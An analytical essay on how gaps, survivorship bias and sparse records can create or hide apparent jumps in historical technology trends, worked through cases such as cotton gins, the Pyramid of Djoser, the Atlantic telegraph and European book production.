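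The failures that do survive in the record are a biased selection too. The 1858 cable worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and a boiler explosion on its maiden voyage killed six people. Both are in AI Impacts' data because they were spectacular. A ship that was slightly larger than its rivals and lost money just as quickly would be much harder to find. This biases the record towards jumps, since failed projects far ahead of the trend are more likely to be remembered than those only a little ahead of it.

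Historians of technology have complained about the neglect of failure for decades. According to an abstract in the programme of iCHSTM (2013), an international history of science congress, Howard Mumford Jones called for more research on failed innovations in 1959. He argued that studying only successes would make technology seem to have followed a straight, rational path from one success to the next. Others repeated his call, but research on failure remained a minor subject until at least the late 1980s. Bauer (2021), in *Verborgene Flops* ("Hidden Flops"), finds that half a century of such appeals has not helped much, even though most innovations fail.

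The difficulty arises partly because "failure" covers many things. Coopersmith, in *The Elephant in the Room*, includes collapsed companies and devices that don't work, but also poor economics and late delivery. Gooday, in *Re-writing the "book of blots"*, criticises historians for not stating their assumptions when they call a technology a failure. Some treat failures as a separate, defective class of technology, while others see failure as an ordinary step towards success. The label is also hard to apply to a technology like the *Great Eastern*, which failed as a passenger ship and then laid the successful cable of 1866.

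A technology can also disappear without being worse than what replaced it, so some abandoned technologies may have held performance records. *To fail by looking at all ‘failed’ technology as failure* (Improbable Research, 2012) discusses an article by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan about "failed machines" that worked well but that people no longer use. Cowan studied why households ended up with electric refrigerators instead of gas ones, which had no compressor and were very quiet. A history of refrigerator noise based only on electric models would leave out the gas ones and make the first quiet electric refrigerator look like a bigger advance than it was.

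### Trends that nobody compiled

The losses described so far remove points or attempts from a trend, but sometimes the whole trend is missing. Of the 38 trends for which AI Impacts found data, 12 (32%) had a large robust discontinuity. Suppose another 38 technologies stagnated and nobody compiled their figures. Including them would halve the share to 12 out of 76, or 16%. The number of missing trends here is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The share would fall only if jumps were less common in the missing trends than in the recorded ones. That is true by definition of technologies that never improved, but not necessarily of the rest.

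Research on technology costs gives some idea of how this selection works. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested forecasting methods on cost series for 66 technologies, which they chose mainly by whether data were available. Most of their chemical series, for example, end around 1972 because the figures come from a book that a consulting firm published that year.

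Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because the data did not show a statistically significant improvement. These included crude oil, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. This made sense because they wanted to study improving technologies. But the remaining 53 give too favourable a picture of technology in general. The median cost fell by about 7% a year among the 53, compared with about 6% among all 66.

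That difference is small, but it reflects only technologies with a published series. Even among these, price trends vary widely. The price of a solar module fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend. Coal has a long price history because people kept buying it. A product that never got cheaper and people stopped buying would be much less likely to have one.

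### How fast do untracked technologies improve?

Researchers had reliable performance figures for about 30 areas of technology, which account for less than 15% of US patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents to estimate rates of improvement for the rest.

They began with about 5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. The US and international patent systems sort inventions into different categories, so they grouped patents that had both the same US category and the same international category. For example, patents listed under "internal-combustion engines" in one system and "combustion engines" in the other became one domain. This produced 1,757 domains with at least 100 patents each.

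Next they measured how central each domain's patents were in the network of citations. A patent is central if it often lies on the chains of citations that link earlier inventions to later ones. Because citation habits differ between fields and periods, the team compared each patent with 1,000 randomly reshuffled versions of the network and converted the result to a score between 0 and 1. In the 30 measured domains, higher average scores went with faster improvement. The fitted relationship, apart from a small statistical correction, is:

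K = exp(6.22X − 4.97)

X is a domain's average centrality score and K is its estimated yearly rate of improvement. K is about 15% when X is 0.5 and about 29% when X is 0.6, so small differences in centrality produce large differences in the estimate.

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists both measured and patent-based rates for the 30 domains, so readers can compare them with the full set. Its patent-based rates use a slightly different version of the centrality score.

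| | 30 domains, measured | 30 domains, from patents | 1,757 domains, from patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly improvement | 21.7% | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| Share improving by less than 12.5% | 40% | 40% | Over 60% |
| Share improving by less than 25% | 60% | 67% | 83% |

The measured domains and the full set have fairly similar averages, but slow technologies are much more common in the full set. A researcher who relied only on the measured domains would therefore overestimate how fast a typical technology improves. The slowest domains include candles, clothes hangers and hammocks, which, unsurprisingly, have no performance records.

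The fastest domains are mostly unmeasured as well. All of the top 20 involve software, where Singh and colleagues say people have rarely, if ever, measured performance over the long term. The available records therefore seem to miss both the fastest and the slowest technologies. The very fast domains also raise the overall average, which partly hides the large number of slow ones. Attention seems to make little difference to speed, since the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in estimated rates.

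The individual estimates can be far off. Electronic computation improved by a measured 33% a year, but the patent method gives 102%. For genome sequencing the estimate is too low, at 12% against a measured 29%. The highest estimates are especially doubtful because they extend the formula far beyond the data behind it. The fastest measured domain improved by 65% a year, while the estimate for network management software is 229%. In the version of the study that MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* describes, the top rate is 216% and belongs to a different software domain. In both versions, though, more than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year.

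The method also assumes that centrality and progress are related in the same way in unmeasured domains as in the 30 measured ones. Checking this would require the measurements those domains lack. If researchers tend to measure technologies that have done well, the formula may carry some of that bias into every estimate.

Patent data also have survivorship problems. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, point out that some discoveries can't be patented and that inventors keep others secret. The dataset starts in 1976, so it can't include technologies abandoned by then. The 100-patent minimum excludes more than 11,000 smaller domains, which together hold about 2% of the patents. Singh and colleagues note that some of these may be promising new fields, but a technology that inventors tried briefly and gave up would also end up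 there.

Even perfect estimates of this kind would correct only the figure for the typical speed of progress, because they give each domain a single average rate. A technology that improved steadily can have the same average as one that leapt forward once. Superconductors, one of the 30 measured domains, have seven data points between 1970 and 1995 and a rate of 9.5% a year. A steady exponential trend fits superconductors worse than it fits any other domain, and the average alone does not show the jump in 1987.

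## How can missing data make gradual progress look like a jump?

A series with few data points, like the one for superconductors, produces a false jump only if the researcher's estimate of the previous rate is too low or one of the recorded values is wrong. If progress is steady and the estimate is right, the size of the jump, D, is zero however long the gap. For example, a measure that rises by two units a year gains 100 units in 50 years, so D = 100 / 2 − 50 = 0.

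### How a gap magnifies an error in the rate

Write s for the true rate of progress during a gap of Δt years, and r for the rate that the researcher estimated from earlier points. The measure gains s × Δt during the gap, so:

D = (s × Δt) / r − Δt = (s / r − 1) × Δt

If the true rate is three times the estimate, a 50-year gap gives D = (3 − 1) × 50 = 100 years. This counts as a large discontinuity, although progress never departed from a steady pace. The longer the gap, the smaller the error that will do this:

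| Gap between points | s / r that gives a 10-year jump | s / r that gives a 100-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 | 101 |
| 10 years | 2 | 11 |
| 50 years | 1.2 | 3 |
| 100 years | 1.1 | 2 |
| 1,000 years | 1.01 | 1.1 |

With one data point per century, a 10% error in the estimate is enough to create a moderate discontinuity, whereas with yearly data the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 11. AI Impacts compiled a series with one point per century for the number of manuscripts and books produced, to see whether the printing press caused a jump. It found several discontinuities, including one after the press appeared. Grace isn't impressed by them, because a somewhat noisy trend with one point per century will sometimes be a century ahead of the best guess.

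A researcher can underestimate the rate of progress without making a mistake, because progress may have sped up after the last data point. Suppose a measure has risen at a constant rate for centuries, and the rate triples at the start of a 20-year gap in the data. The next point then shows 60 years' worth of progress in 20 years, a jump of 40 years. Yearly data would show the measure getting ahead of the old trend by about two years at a time, too little to count as a discontinuity. The acceleration is real, but it looks like a jump because the gap makes the whole 40-year lead appear at a single point.

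An exponential trend can cause the same problem if a researcher treats it as linear. Suppose a measure doubles every 25 years, with recorded values of 100, then 400 fifty years later, and 1,600 fifty years after that. The linear rate over the first half-century is 6 units a year, so the last value seems to be 1,200 / 6 − 50 = 150 years ahead of the trend. On a logarithmic scale, the last value is on trend and D is zero. With yearly data, no single year would be more than about two years ahead, even at the linear rate. The risk of this error is a good reason to treat ambiguous curves as exponential, as AI Impacts does.

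Accelerations seem to be common. Grace noticed a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She suggests, as a quick observation, that a discontinuity may be a sign of more fast progress to come. Gaps in the data could account for part of the overlap between these changes and discontinuities, because an acceleration during a gap shows up as a discontinuity at the end of it.

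### Cotton gins

Cotton gins show how large such a jump can get. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* measures progress in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. Whitney's gin of 1793 comes out 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, while two much more obscure machines each come out over 1,000 years ahead. One is the foot gin, dated to 1747, which a worker drove with a treadle, leaving both hands free to feed in cotton. The other is Joseph Eve's gin of 1788, which fed itself and ran on animal, wind or water power.

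The figures come mostly from second-hand or third-hand claims about unspecified observations in the 1700s. The team used only the claims it judged credible, but it would not be surprised if it had misclassified some. Its sources disagree about more than output. Some describe a man named Barclay as a slave, while another tells his story as that of a plantation owner.

The team also dated each figure by when someone made the claim, because invention dates are hard to find and gins probably improved between named types. A report from 1747 could describe a gin that had been in use for years. An error of a decade or two is as large as Whitney's entire jump, though it makes little difference to a jump of 1,000 years.

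The thousand-year figures are large mainly because earlier progress was so slow. In AI Impacts' data, output per worker grew by around 0.05% a year before the foot gin and around 4% a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, output takes almost 1,400 years to double, so a gin that produced only 65% more than the one before it would be 1,000 years ahead of the trend if it appeared soon afterwards. One that produced 5% more would be almost 100 years ahead.

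The huge jumps are therefore compatible with accounts of modest improvement. *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War*, a historian's essay in Commonplace, says that replacing hand cranks with treadles and flywheels raised productivity, but not dramatically.

AI Impacts is unsure about these two jumps because its early data are so incomplete, and the formula above gives a rough idea of how large a jump gaps alone could create. If output had grown steadily by 4% a year from 1747 to 1788, it would have grown at about 78 times the old rate. A researcher who still used the old rate would then find a jump of roughly (78 − 1) × 41, or about 3,200 years.

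More data would shrink this figure but might not reduce it to zero. Even with yearly records, the first year of 4% growth would be about 77 years ahead of the old trend, which still counts as a moderate discontinuity. The second year would be much the same, and AI Impacts would then start a new trend with no further jumps. Growth would have had to speed up in stages to avoid any discontinuity. It may well have done so, but the surviving claims are too sparse to show it.

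Whitney's gin looks unimpressive by comparison because AI Impacts measures it against the faster rate. At the pre-1747 rate, the same gain would have taken more than 2,000 years.

His figure also has a gap, because the team found no plausible number for the original machine, only for the improved versions that other people soon built. The best of these came two years later and was 23 years ahead of the trend, so the original would have been 25 years ahead if it had performed just as well. If the original accounted for half of the progress since Eve's gin, it would have been 13 years ahead.

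Whitney left an estimate, but AI Impacts considers it too outlandish to use. He claimed that two people with his gin could match a hundred foot ginners, which comes to 1,250 pounds per person per day. Estimates from slightly later are below 400 pounds. Accepting his number would have added at least 29 years to the jump, at 4% growth a year. Commonplace also calls the fiftyfold claim an exaggeration, though it notes that even a tenth of that gain would have been significant.

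Much of the data comes from Angela Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003), and Lakwete argues that the gin's history in America was one of continuity. In her account, each machine took over another part of the ginner's work. Rollers replaced the pinching of thumb and finger, the foot gin freed the hands, barrel gins replaced human power with animals or water, and Eve's gin took over the feeding. Saw gins, which developed from Whitney's design, then competed with roller gins for decades.

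This supports the idea that the record is missing intermediate steps. It is weaker evidence about output per worker, which Lakwete was not trying to plot. She also calls Whitney's gin "as unexpected as it was unprecedented" and says barrel gins barely improved productivity. AI Impacts points out that she may mean something different by continuity.

Records of cotton production are denser, so they provide a partial check. US production was already growing rapidly in the few years of data before 1793 and continued on much the same path afterwards. Earlier export figures roughly fit the same curve. This counts against the popular story that Whitney's gin suddenly transformed the industry. Ginning may still have jumped, since something else may have been limiting production.

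According to Commonplace, much of that story comes from a patent suit in which Whitney's business partner argued that cotton could never have succeeded in much of the South without the new gin. The judge largely agreed and repeated the argument in his decision. No comparable legend drew attention to Eve's gin.

### The Pyramid of Djoser

Some jumps are too big for missing data to explain. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, the Pyramid of Djoser, built in Egypt around 2650 BC, is about 9,000 years ahead of the trend. It was 62.5 metres tall. According to Grace, the record height among known structures before it had taken 7,000 years to rise from 5 to 13 metres.

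The Pyramid of Djoser is a convincing jump because it was nearly five times as tall as the previous record, not because of the number of years of progress it represents. Growth had been so slow that a century added only about 18 centimetres to a 13-metre building, so a pyramid of just 16 metres would already have counted as a large discontinuity. A single forgotten tower could have explained that smaller jump, but the actual one is much harder to explain away.

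The previous record holder was the Anu Ziggurat, a temple platform in the Sumerian city of Uruk. Grace doubts its listed height of 13 metres, because the temple on top looks about as tall as the platform. To see how much this matters, we can redo the sum with rounded dates. World Economic Forum's *These are the world's tallest structures throughout history* (2019) places the ziggurat nearly 4,000 years after the Tower of Jericho, which suggests a date of around 4000 BC and a gap of about 1,350 years. AI Impacts treats early heights as growing exponentially, so the calculation uses natural logarithms:

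r = ln(13 / 5) / 7,000 ≈ 0.00014 a year

D = ln(62.5 / 13) / r − 1,350 ≈ 10,200 years

This is somewhat more than AI Impacts' figure because the dates are only approximate. If the ziggurat was 26 metres tall, the earlier trend becomes steeper and the pyramid's lead over it smaller:

| Tallest structure around 4000 BC | Pyramid of Djoser's lead over the trend |
|---|---|
| 13 metres (listed height of the ziggurat) | About 10,200 years |
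| 26 metres (twice the listed height) | About 2,400 years |
| 40 metres (invented) | About 150 years |
| 41.5 metres (invented) | Almost none |

Doubling the ziggurat's height removes about three quarters of the jump but still leaves more than two thousand years. An unknown building from the same period would need to be over three times the ziggurat's listed height to eliminate the jump. One built only 50 years before the pyramid would need to be about 60 metres tall just to bring the jump below 100 years.

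Such a building would itself have been a jump. A 60-metre tower in 2700 BC would have been almost 10,000 years ahead of the trend, so finding one would only move the discontinuity back by 50 years. Removing the discontinuity would take a long series of lost buildings, each a little taller than the last. Builders could have made some of these from timber or mud brick, which survive less well than stone, but people would have to have forgotten all of them. AI Impacts accepts that its early records are presumably incomplete, but it also thinks the large early discontinuities are unlikely to depend much on exactly which records it has.

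The later jumps are less clear. Egyptians broke the height record five times in about a hundred years, eventually reaching 146.5 metres. The second of these pyramids, at Meidum, is around 1,000 years ahead of the old trend, but Grace does not consider this jump robust because nobody could say what trend to expect after the Pyramid of Djoser. The next, the Bent Pyramid, seems to be 12 years ahead, but AI Impacts ignores this result because the construction date is too uncertain for such a small jump to be meaningful.

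### Columbus's second voyage

Even a short gap can produce a false jump if the last value before it is unusually low. Columbus's second voyage came only a year after his slow first one, yet the difference in speed between them equals 1,465 years of progress at the previous rate. That rate covers a much longer period than the year between the voyages. AI Impacts collected speeds for drifting across the Atlantic and for Viking ships as evidence about it.

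The 1,465-year jump therefore reflects both an ordinary difference in speed between two voyages and an extremely slow long-term trend. Columbus's second voyage averaged 5.8 knots. If someone else had crossed in 1492 at a speed halfway between those of his two voyages, the jump would still have been over 700 years, or slightly less once the faster crossing had raised the previous rate of progress. To bring it below 100 years, the unknown sailor would have had to close about 93% of the difference, which would have required only one crossing at nearly the speed of Columbus's second voyage.

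The team ran a similar test on Concorde, the supersonic airliner that crossed at 1,035 knots in 1973. It found no records for the fifteen years before that flight, so Concorde's 19-year jump could have resulted from missing data. The 1979 subsonic record belonged to an aircraft from 1965. If the same type had flown equally fast in 1965, the team found, Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead. The extra record reduces Concorde's gain in speed, but it also shortens the gap from fifteen years to eight, so the formula subtracts less. Only an earlier supersonic crossing could make much difference, and the team found none, though it can't rule one out.

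Concorde passes the robustness test because a slower aircraft could not have removed most of its lead. Columbus's jump fails because a single ordinary voyage could have removed nearly all of it. Neither his second voyage nor the two early cotton gins are among the ten events with a large robust discontinuity.

### What happens to jumps in share prices when the gaps shrink

We usually can't go back and collect missing data on old technologies, but financial researchers can fill gaps in price data because exchanges record every trade. For decades they measured jumps in prices with data taken once a month, once a day or, more recently, every five minutes. Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij (2014), in *Fact or friction*, checked what happened to those jumps when they used every trade instead.

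The study covered the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, two funds that track American share indexes, and three currency pairs, from January 2007 to March 2011. The cleaned data contained well over four billion observations, timed to the millisecond.

Researchers estimated how much of the movement in prices came from jumps by comparing two totals. The first adds up the square of every price change and captures all the movement. The second multiplies the size of each change by the size of the one before it, then adds up the products. This captures ordinary movement but mostly leaves out jumps, because a huge change usually has small changes on either side. After some scaling, the difference between the totals is the part due to jumps. Individual trades also contain noise, since prices bounce between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, so the researchers averaged neighbouring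 prices before calculating the totals.

The share of price variation that seemed to come from jumps fell as the data became denser:

| | Every 15 minutes | Every 5 minutes | Every trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual shares | 11.9% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Currencies | 9.2% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Index funds | 8.5% | 3.9% | −1.3% |

The true share can't be negative, so the last figure reflects measurement error around a value close to zero.

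The team also used a standard test to find individual jumps in five-minute data. It found an average of 178 per company, with an average size of 1.1%. The researchers then searched the trades within each of those intervals for the largest break between consecutive prices, which averaged only 0.08%. In most cases, the price had moved quickly through many small steps. A few breaks were large, including one of 5.4% in the shares of the insurer Travelers, so some jumps were probably genuine.

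When the team applied a version of the test to the trade data itself, it found 78 jumps per company, with an average size of 0.34%. For the currencies, the average number of jumps fell from 315 to 63. For the index funds, it hardly changed, from 79 to 82, but the jumps were less than half as large.

During the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, for example, five-minute data on S&P 500 futures, which are contracts tied to an index of large American companies, seem to contain several very large jumps. The individual trades show prices falling and recovering extremely fast, but without obvious breaks.

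Christensen and colleagues also simulated prices that never jumped but became three times as volatile for the equivalent of 15 minutes in an eight-hour day. Over 10,000 runs, the usual method attributed some of this movement to jumps, and more of it when observations were further apart. They derived an error roughly proportional to the spacing between observations. Similarly, the size of the false jump in a technology series, (s / r − 1) × Δt, is proportional to the gap.

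Coarse data is still useful. A trader who checks prices once an hour can experience a fast slide as a jump and lose money, and Christensen and colleagues think models with jumps remain useful for such people. A government that learns of a rival's secret weapon only when it is finished is in much the same position, even if engineers improved the weapon gradually.

### Unemployment figures that were too volatile

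Filling gaps with estimates can distort a series as much as leaving them empty. Christina Romer's *Spurious Volatility in Historical Unemployment Data* (1986) examined the belief that American unemployment had become much more stable since the Second World War. The modern figures come from a regular survey that began in 1940. For earlier years, the economist Stanley Lebergott used censuses taken every ten years and estimated the years in between.

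To estimate employment in some large industries, he assumed that it rose and fell in proportion to output, but firms are slow to fire people in bad years and to hire in good ones. He also assumed that the share of people working or looking for work followed a straight line over time, although some people stop looking during a slump. Both assumptions make his unemployment estimates too high in bad years and too low in good ones.

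In an invented example, 95 of the 100 people in a labour force have jobs, and output falls by 6%. Under Lebergott's approach, estimated employment also falls by 6%, to about 89, and estimated unemployment rises from 5% to 10.7%. If firms actually cut only 3% of jobs and one person gives up looking for work, unemployment rises to just 6.9%.

Romer couldn't recover the missing yearly figures, so she rebuilt the postwar figures with an approximation of Lebergott's methods, as if she too had only occasional benchmark years. She reproduced his approach for construction, manufacturing and trade, and used the actual employment figures for everything else. Because an unusual census year could have affected the result, she made five versions, with benchmarks starting in each year from 1948 to 1952. The rebuilt series was nearly as volatile as the one for the years before 1930. Romer concluded that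 the apparent stabilisation came from better data collection.

Other economists disagreed about how much had really changed. De Long (1988) objected that Romer's estimates were artificially smooth because her historical series for national output left out some of the real variation. James and Thomas (2007), in *Romer revisited*, used evidence on the unemployment of individual American men in the late nineteenth century. They found that unemployment had become less volatile over the century, and attributed this to changes in how the labour market worked. Romer's experiment still shows that the old method can add volatility, but even if a method exaggerates a change, some of the change may be real.

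### How far the comparison with technology goes

The share-price study found that jumps contributed several times less to price movements than they appeared to in coarse data. We can't apply the same reduction to AI Impacts' count, because it can include rapid but continuous improvements over several months, while a jump in finance has to be practically instantaneous. Under the financial definition, many real technological jumps would no longer count as jumps if someone recorded the progress weekly.

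Someone who sees a share price at noon and at five past can also be fairly sure that people traded in between, so there were intermediate prices to record. A gap in a technology series may mean that nobody wrote down the intermediate results, as with cotton gins, or that there weren't any. More data on bridges wouldn't reveal a series of record spans between 1929 and 1931 if engineers didn't build any, and the same is true of non-stop Atlantic flights before 1919. More complete records can remove a jump only if progress on the same measure was gradual.

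Romer's approach is easier to apply to technology, since a researcher can delete points from a well-documented series and see whether false jumps appear. But her method depended on good modern data on the same quantity, and on assuming that the labour market had behaved roughly the same way before the war. For cotton gins, a researcher would have to assume that eighteenth-century progress followed the same pattern as progress in some later, better-recorded technology, and Lakwete's history gives little basis for choosing that technology.

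## How can sparse data hide a real jump?

Deleting points from a well-documented series can hide real jumps as well as create false ones. The formula subtracts the years between two data points, so if a measure jumps and then stays flat, each flat year before the next data point makes the calculated jump one year smaller.

### When progress stalls after a jump

Suppose a measure rises by r units a year, then suddenly gains J years' worth of progress, or r × J units, and stops. If the last data point comes just before the jump and the next one G years later, the measured size is:

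D = (r × J) / r − G = J − G

A jump equal to 40 years of progress at the earlier rate can disappear in a 40-year gap between records. For example, a measure that has been rising by two units a year leaps from 600 to 680 and stays there for 40 years. Yearly data would show the jump, but the first and last values alone show a gain of 80 units in 40 years, which is the old rate.

| Real jump | Measured after a 10-year stall | After a 40-year stall | After a 100-year stall |
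|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 30 | 0 | −60 |
| 130 years | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 400 years | 390 | 360 | 300 |

A stall can hide a jump or make a large one look moderate. Ordinary progress before the jump makes no difference, because each year of it adds one year to both the gain and the gap.

The *Great Eastern* was followed by a stall of this kind. Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size and notes that, on many measures, it apparently took 40 years for anyone to build a larger ship. If the *Great Eastern* were missing from the record, its successor would look about 360 years ahead, and we would credit the jump to the wrong ship. If the missing ship had been only 40 years ahead, the trend would have caught up by the time its successor was built, and the record would show no jump.

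The 400-year figure assumes exponential growth, but the data on naval ships fit a hyperbola better, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a fixed date. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead, and a stall of a few years would have been enough to hide the jump.

### When a jump loses its date

If progress continues at the old rate after a jump, the jump keeps its size however long the gap, but nobody can tell when it happened or whether it was sudden. Suppose the same measure leaps from 600 to 680 and then carries on at two units a year. Twenty years later it stands at 720:

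D = 120 / 2 − 20 = 40 years

A measure that rose steadily at six units a year, three times the old rate, would also go from 600 to 720 in twenty years. Both histories share the same two data points, so a researcher can't tell the sudden jump from the acceleration.

A later data point can sometimes show whether there was a jump. After another ten years, the measure would stand at 740 if it had returned to the old rate and at 780 if the faster rate had continued. But a jump can also start a period of faster progress, and then 780 would fit either a jump or a steady faster rate. According to AI Impacts, progress in superconductors sped up in this way, from 0.41 K a year to 5.7 K a year.

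Sparse data can misdate a jump by thousands of years. If every trace of the pyramids had disappeared, the height record would go straight from the 13-metre ziggurat at Uruk to Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. At the earlier rate of growth, buildings would have taken more than 12,000 years longer to reach the cathedral's height. The data would still show an enormous jump, but would date it almost 4,000 years too late and place it in England instead of Egypt.

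### When cautious rules set a jump aside

The rules that keep false jumps out of a count also exclude real ones. AI Impacts doesn't assess a point with fewer than two earlier points in its series, so even a hundredfold improvement doesn't count if it is the second entry.

Poor data can also prevent a verdict later in a series. Physicists can delay a pulse of light by passing it through certain materials, and the longest delay over a short distance may have jumped ahead by a century or more of progress in 1994. AI Impacts considers its data too poor to judge. It also leaves out 1493 to 1841 for transatlantic messages, as it does for passengers. Neither case adds a discontinuity to the count, although nobody has shown that progress was gradual.

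### The Atlantic telegraph cables

The first Atlantic telegraph cable began carrying messages in August 1858. It failed after about a month according to Grace, or six weeks according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. The next working cable came eight years later, and Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support.

The measure is the average speed of a 140-character message across the ocean, a length the team chose somewhat arbitrarily. The length matters because the cable sent words slowly, while the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message of any length. Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours by cable. Grace calculates that at that rate, a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that President Buchanan's 149-word reply took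 10 hours. At that faster rate, a ship would have been faster only for messages longer than about 3,400 words.

Now imagine that the only surviving evidence is a list of the links in operation on the first day of each decade:

| 1 January | Fastest link working that day | Fastest link used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | Steamship | Steamship |
| 1860 | Steamship | Cable of 1858 |
| 1870 | Telegraph cable | Telegraph cable |

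The 1858 cable is missing from the list. A list made on one day has about a 1% chance of including a link that works for a month to six weeks at a random time in a decade. A list made every January would also have missed the 1858 cable, because it started working and failed between one January and the next.

The list still shows a jump, because a later cable lasted, but it shows one where AI Impacts finds two. The two cables' leads of 2,085 and 1,335 years would roughly add up to a single jump of about 3,400 years or more, dated to 1870. If everyone had given up after the first cable failed, the list would show steamships until someone tried again. This could have happened, since Grace suggests that the persistence of Cyrus Field, who led the attempts, may have brought the telegraph forward by years.

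AI Impacts avoids the problem by counting the fastest system that ever worked, whether or not it survived. This works only if someone wrote about the system, as people did about the 1858 cable, which New York celebrated with a parade.

### The printing press

A yearly list records only what exists on one day of the year, so it can miss short-lived successes. A century total includes them but spreads them over a hundred years, so it can hide when a jump happened even if no data is missing. The figures for European book production have this problem.

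Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated Western Europe's output of manuscripts and printed books over thirteen centuries. For manuscripts, they scaled up a sample of surviving copies to allow for losses. They also corrected for under-represented regions and periods (Our World in Data, *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century*). For printed books, they counted the titles in library catalogues and multiplied them by a rough average print run, which they assumed rose from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500 and about 1,000 by 1800.

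The manuscript figures allow for lost copies, but the printed figures aren't corrected for books that have completely disappeared. The method therefore changes at the same time as the technology, and a change of method can produce a break by itself. Here it probably makes the effect of printing look smaller, because the printed figures leave out the lost books.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* combines the two sets of estimates, with one data point per century until 1500 and one every fifty years after that. It finds five discontinuities, of 161 years in 900, 134 in 1200, 23 in 1300, 180 in 1500 and 138 in 1550. The first three came before European printing with movable type. Buringh and Van Zanden attribute almost 60% of the variation in medieval output per person to the number of universities, the number of monasteries and the growth of towns, so the early jumps are probably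 weak evidence of how people made books.

The century totals, which Tentotwo (2011), in *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*, copied from the study for a chart, allow us to check the figure for 1500. Output rose from 2.7 million books in the fourteenth century to 17.6 million in the fifteenth, and the earlier trend was growth of 0.66% a year:

D = ln(17.6 / 2.75) / 0.0066 − 100 ≈ 180 years

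We can also delete every second century and repeat the calculation, which shows how sparser data would change the result:

| Century | Books produced | Jump, using every century | Jump, using the 6th, 8th, 10th and so on | Jump, using the 7th, 9th, 11th and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 202,000 | 161 years | Deleted | No verdict |
| 10th | 136,000 | None | None | Deleted |
| 11th | 212,000 | None | Deleted | None |
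| 12th | 769,000 | 134 years | 101 years | Deleted |
| 13th | 1.8 million | 23 years | Deleted | 83 years |
| 14th | 2.7 million | None | None | Deleted |
| 15th | 17.6 million | 180 years | Deleted | 70 years |

The full series has four jumps up to 1500, but when the data is split in half, one half has a single jump and the other has two. The ninth-century jump is lost in both halves. In the half without the ninth-century point, the jump is hidden because output fell afterwards, returning to the old trend by the tenth century. The other half keeps that point but not its neighbours, which leaves only one earlier point, too few to judge under the rules whether there was a jump. The fifteenth-century jump still appears in the half that keeps its point, but it shrinks from large to moderate.

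None of these versions can isolate the effect of the press. The fifteenth-century total covers about five decades before printing and includes 5 million manuscripts. Without the 12.6 million printed books, the total would have been about 10 years behind the trend, so the 180-year jump depends entirely on them. But the total would be the same whether printers produced a steady 270,000 books a year from 1454 or slowly built up from almost nothing. AI Impacts itself warns that a jump of a hundred years between points a hundred years apart might be imperceptible from one year to the next.

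The series is better evidence of a lasting acceleration. Output doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years afterwards, though AI Impacts cautions that the weak manuscript data could make this change look larger or smaller than it was. According to Our World in Data, Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than in the entire fourteenth century.

### The fifteenth century in five-year steps

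Some manuscripts carry the date on which the scribe finished them, and these provide much more detail. History of Information's *From About 1440 -1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased* reproduces counts that the book historian Paul Needham published in 2009. About 10,400 dated manuscripts survive from the fifteenth century, including 583 from 1436–40, 1,035 from 1466–70 and 531 from 1476–80. Output rose by more than three quarters and then fell by almost half, but the first and last counts alone would suggest that little had changed in forty years.

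Needham's counts of printed editions explain the fall. Presses produced about 325 to 350 surviving editions between the early 1450s and 1469, then more than 400 in 1470 and 1471, and nearly 800 in the next two years. Output therefore rose sharply about two decades after Gutenberg started printing, and about three decades before the data point that contains the jump.

Whether total output jumped at that moment is harder to say. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that dated manuscripts were a constant share of all manuscripts, then comparing the late 1460s with 1472–73. The answer depends on how many copies printers made of each edition and on which earlier rate we use:

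| Average copies per edition | Jump at the long-run rate (doubling every 104 years) | Jump at the rate for dated manuscripts from the late 1420s to the late 1460s (doubling every 26 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 years | None |
| 250 | 74 years | 15 years |
| 500 | 135 years | 30 years |

Depending on which plausible assumptions we use, the spread of printing could therefore be a large discontinuity, a moderate one or none. The estimate compares periods about five years apart, so even the largest figure doesn't show an abrupt change within a single year. Scribes may also have become more likely to date their work, which would make the recent manuscript trend look steeper than it was.

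AI Impacts drew no firm conclusion about whether the printing press was a discontinuity. It wanted to measure how many pages one worker could produce in an hour, but found no such series, so it tried English book prices. The economic historian Gregory Clark found only 32 of these from before 1450. Prices fell after printing arrived, but they had also apparently fallen around 1350, perhaps because paper replaced parchment. The press looks like a discontinuity if the earlier trend starts after that fall, but not clearly if it starts before.

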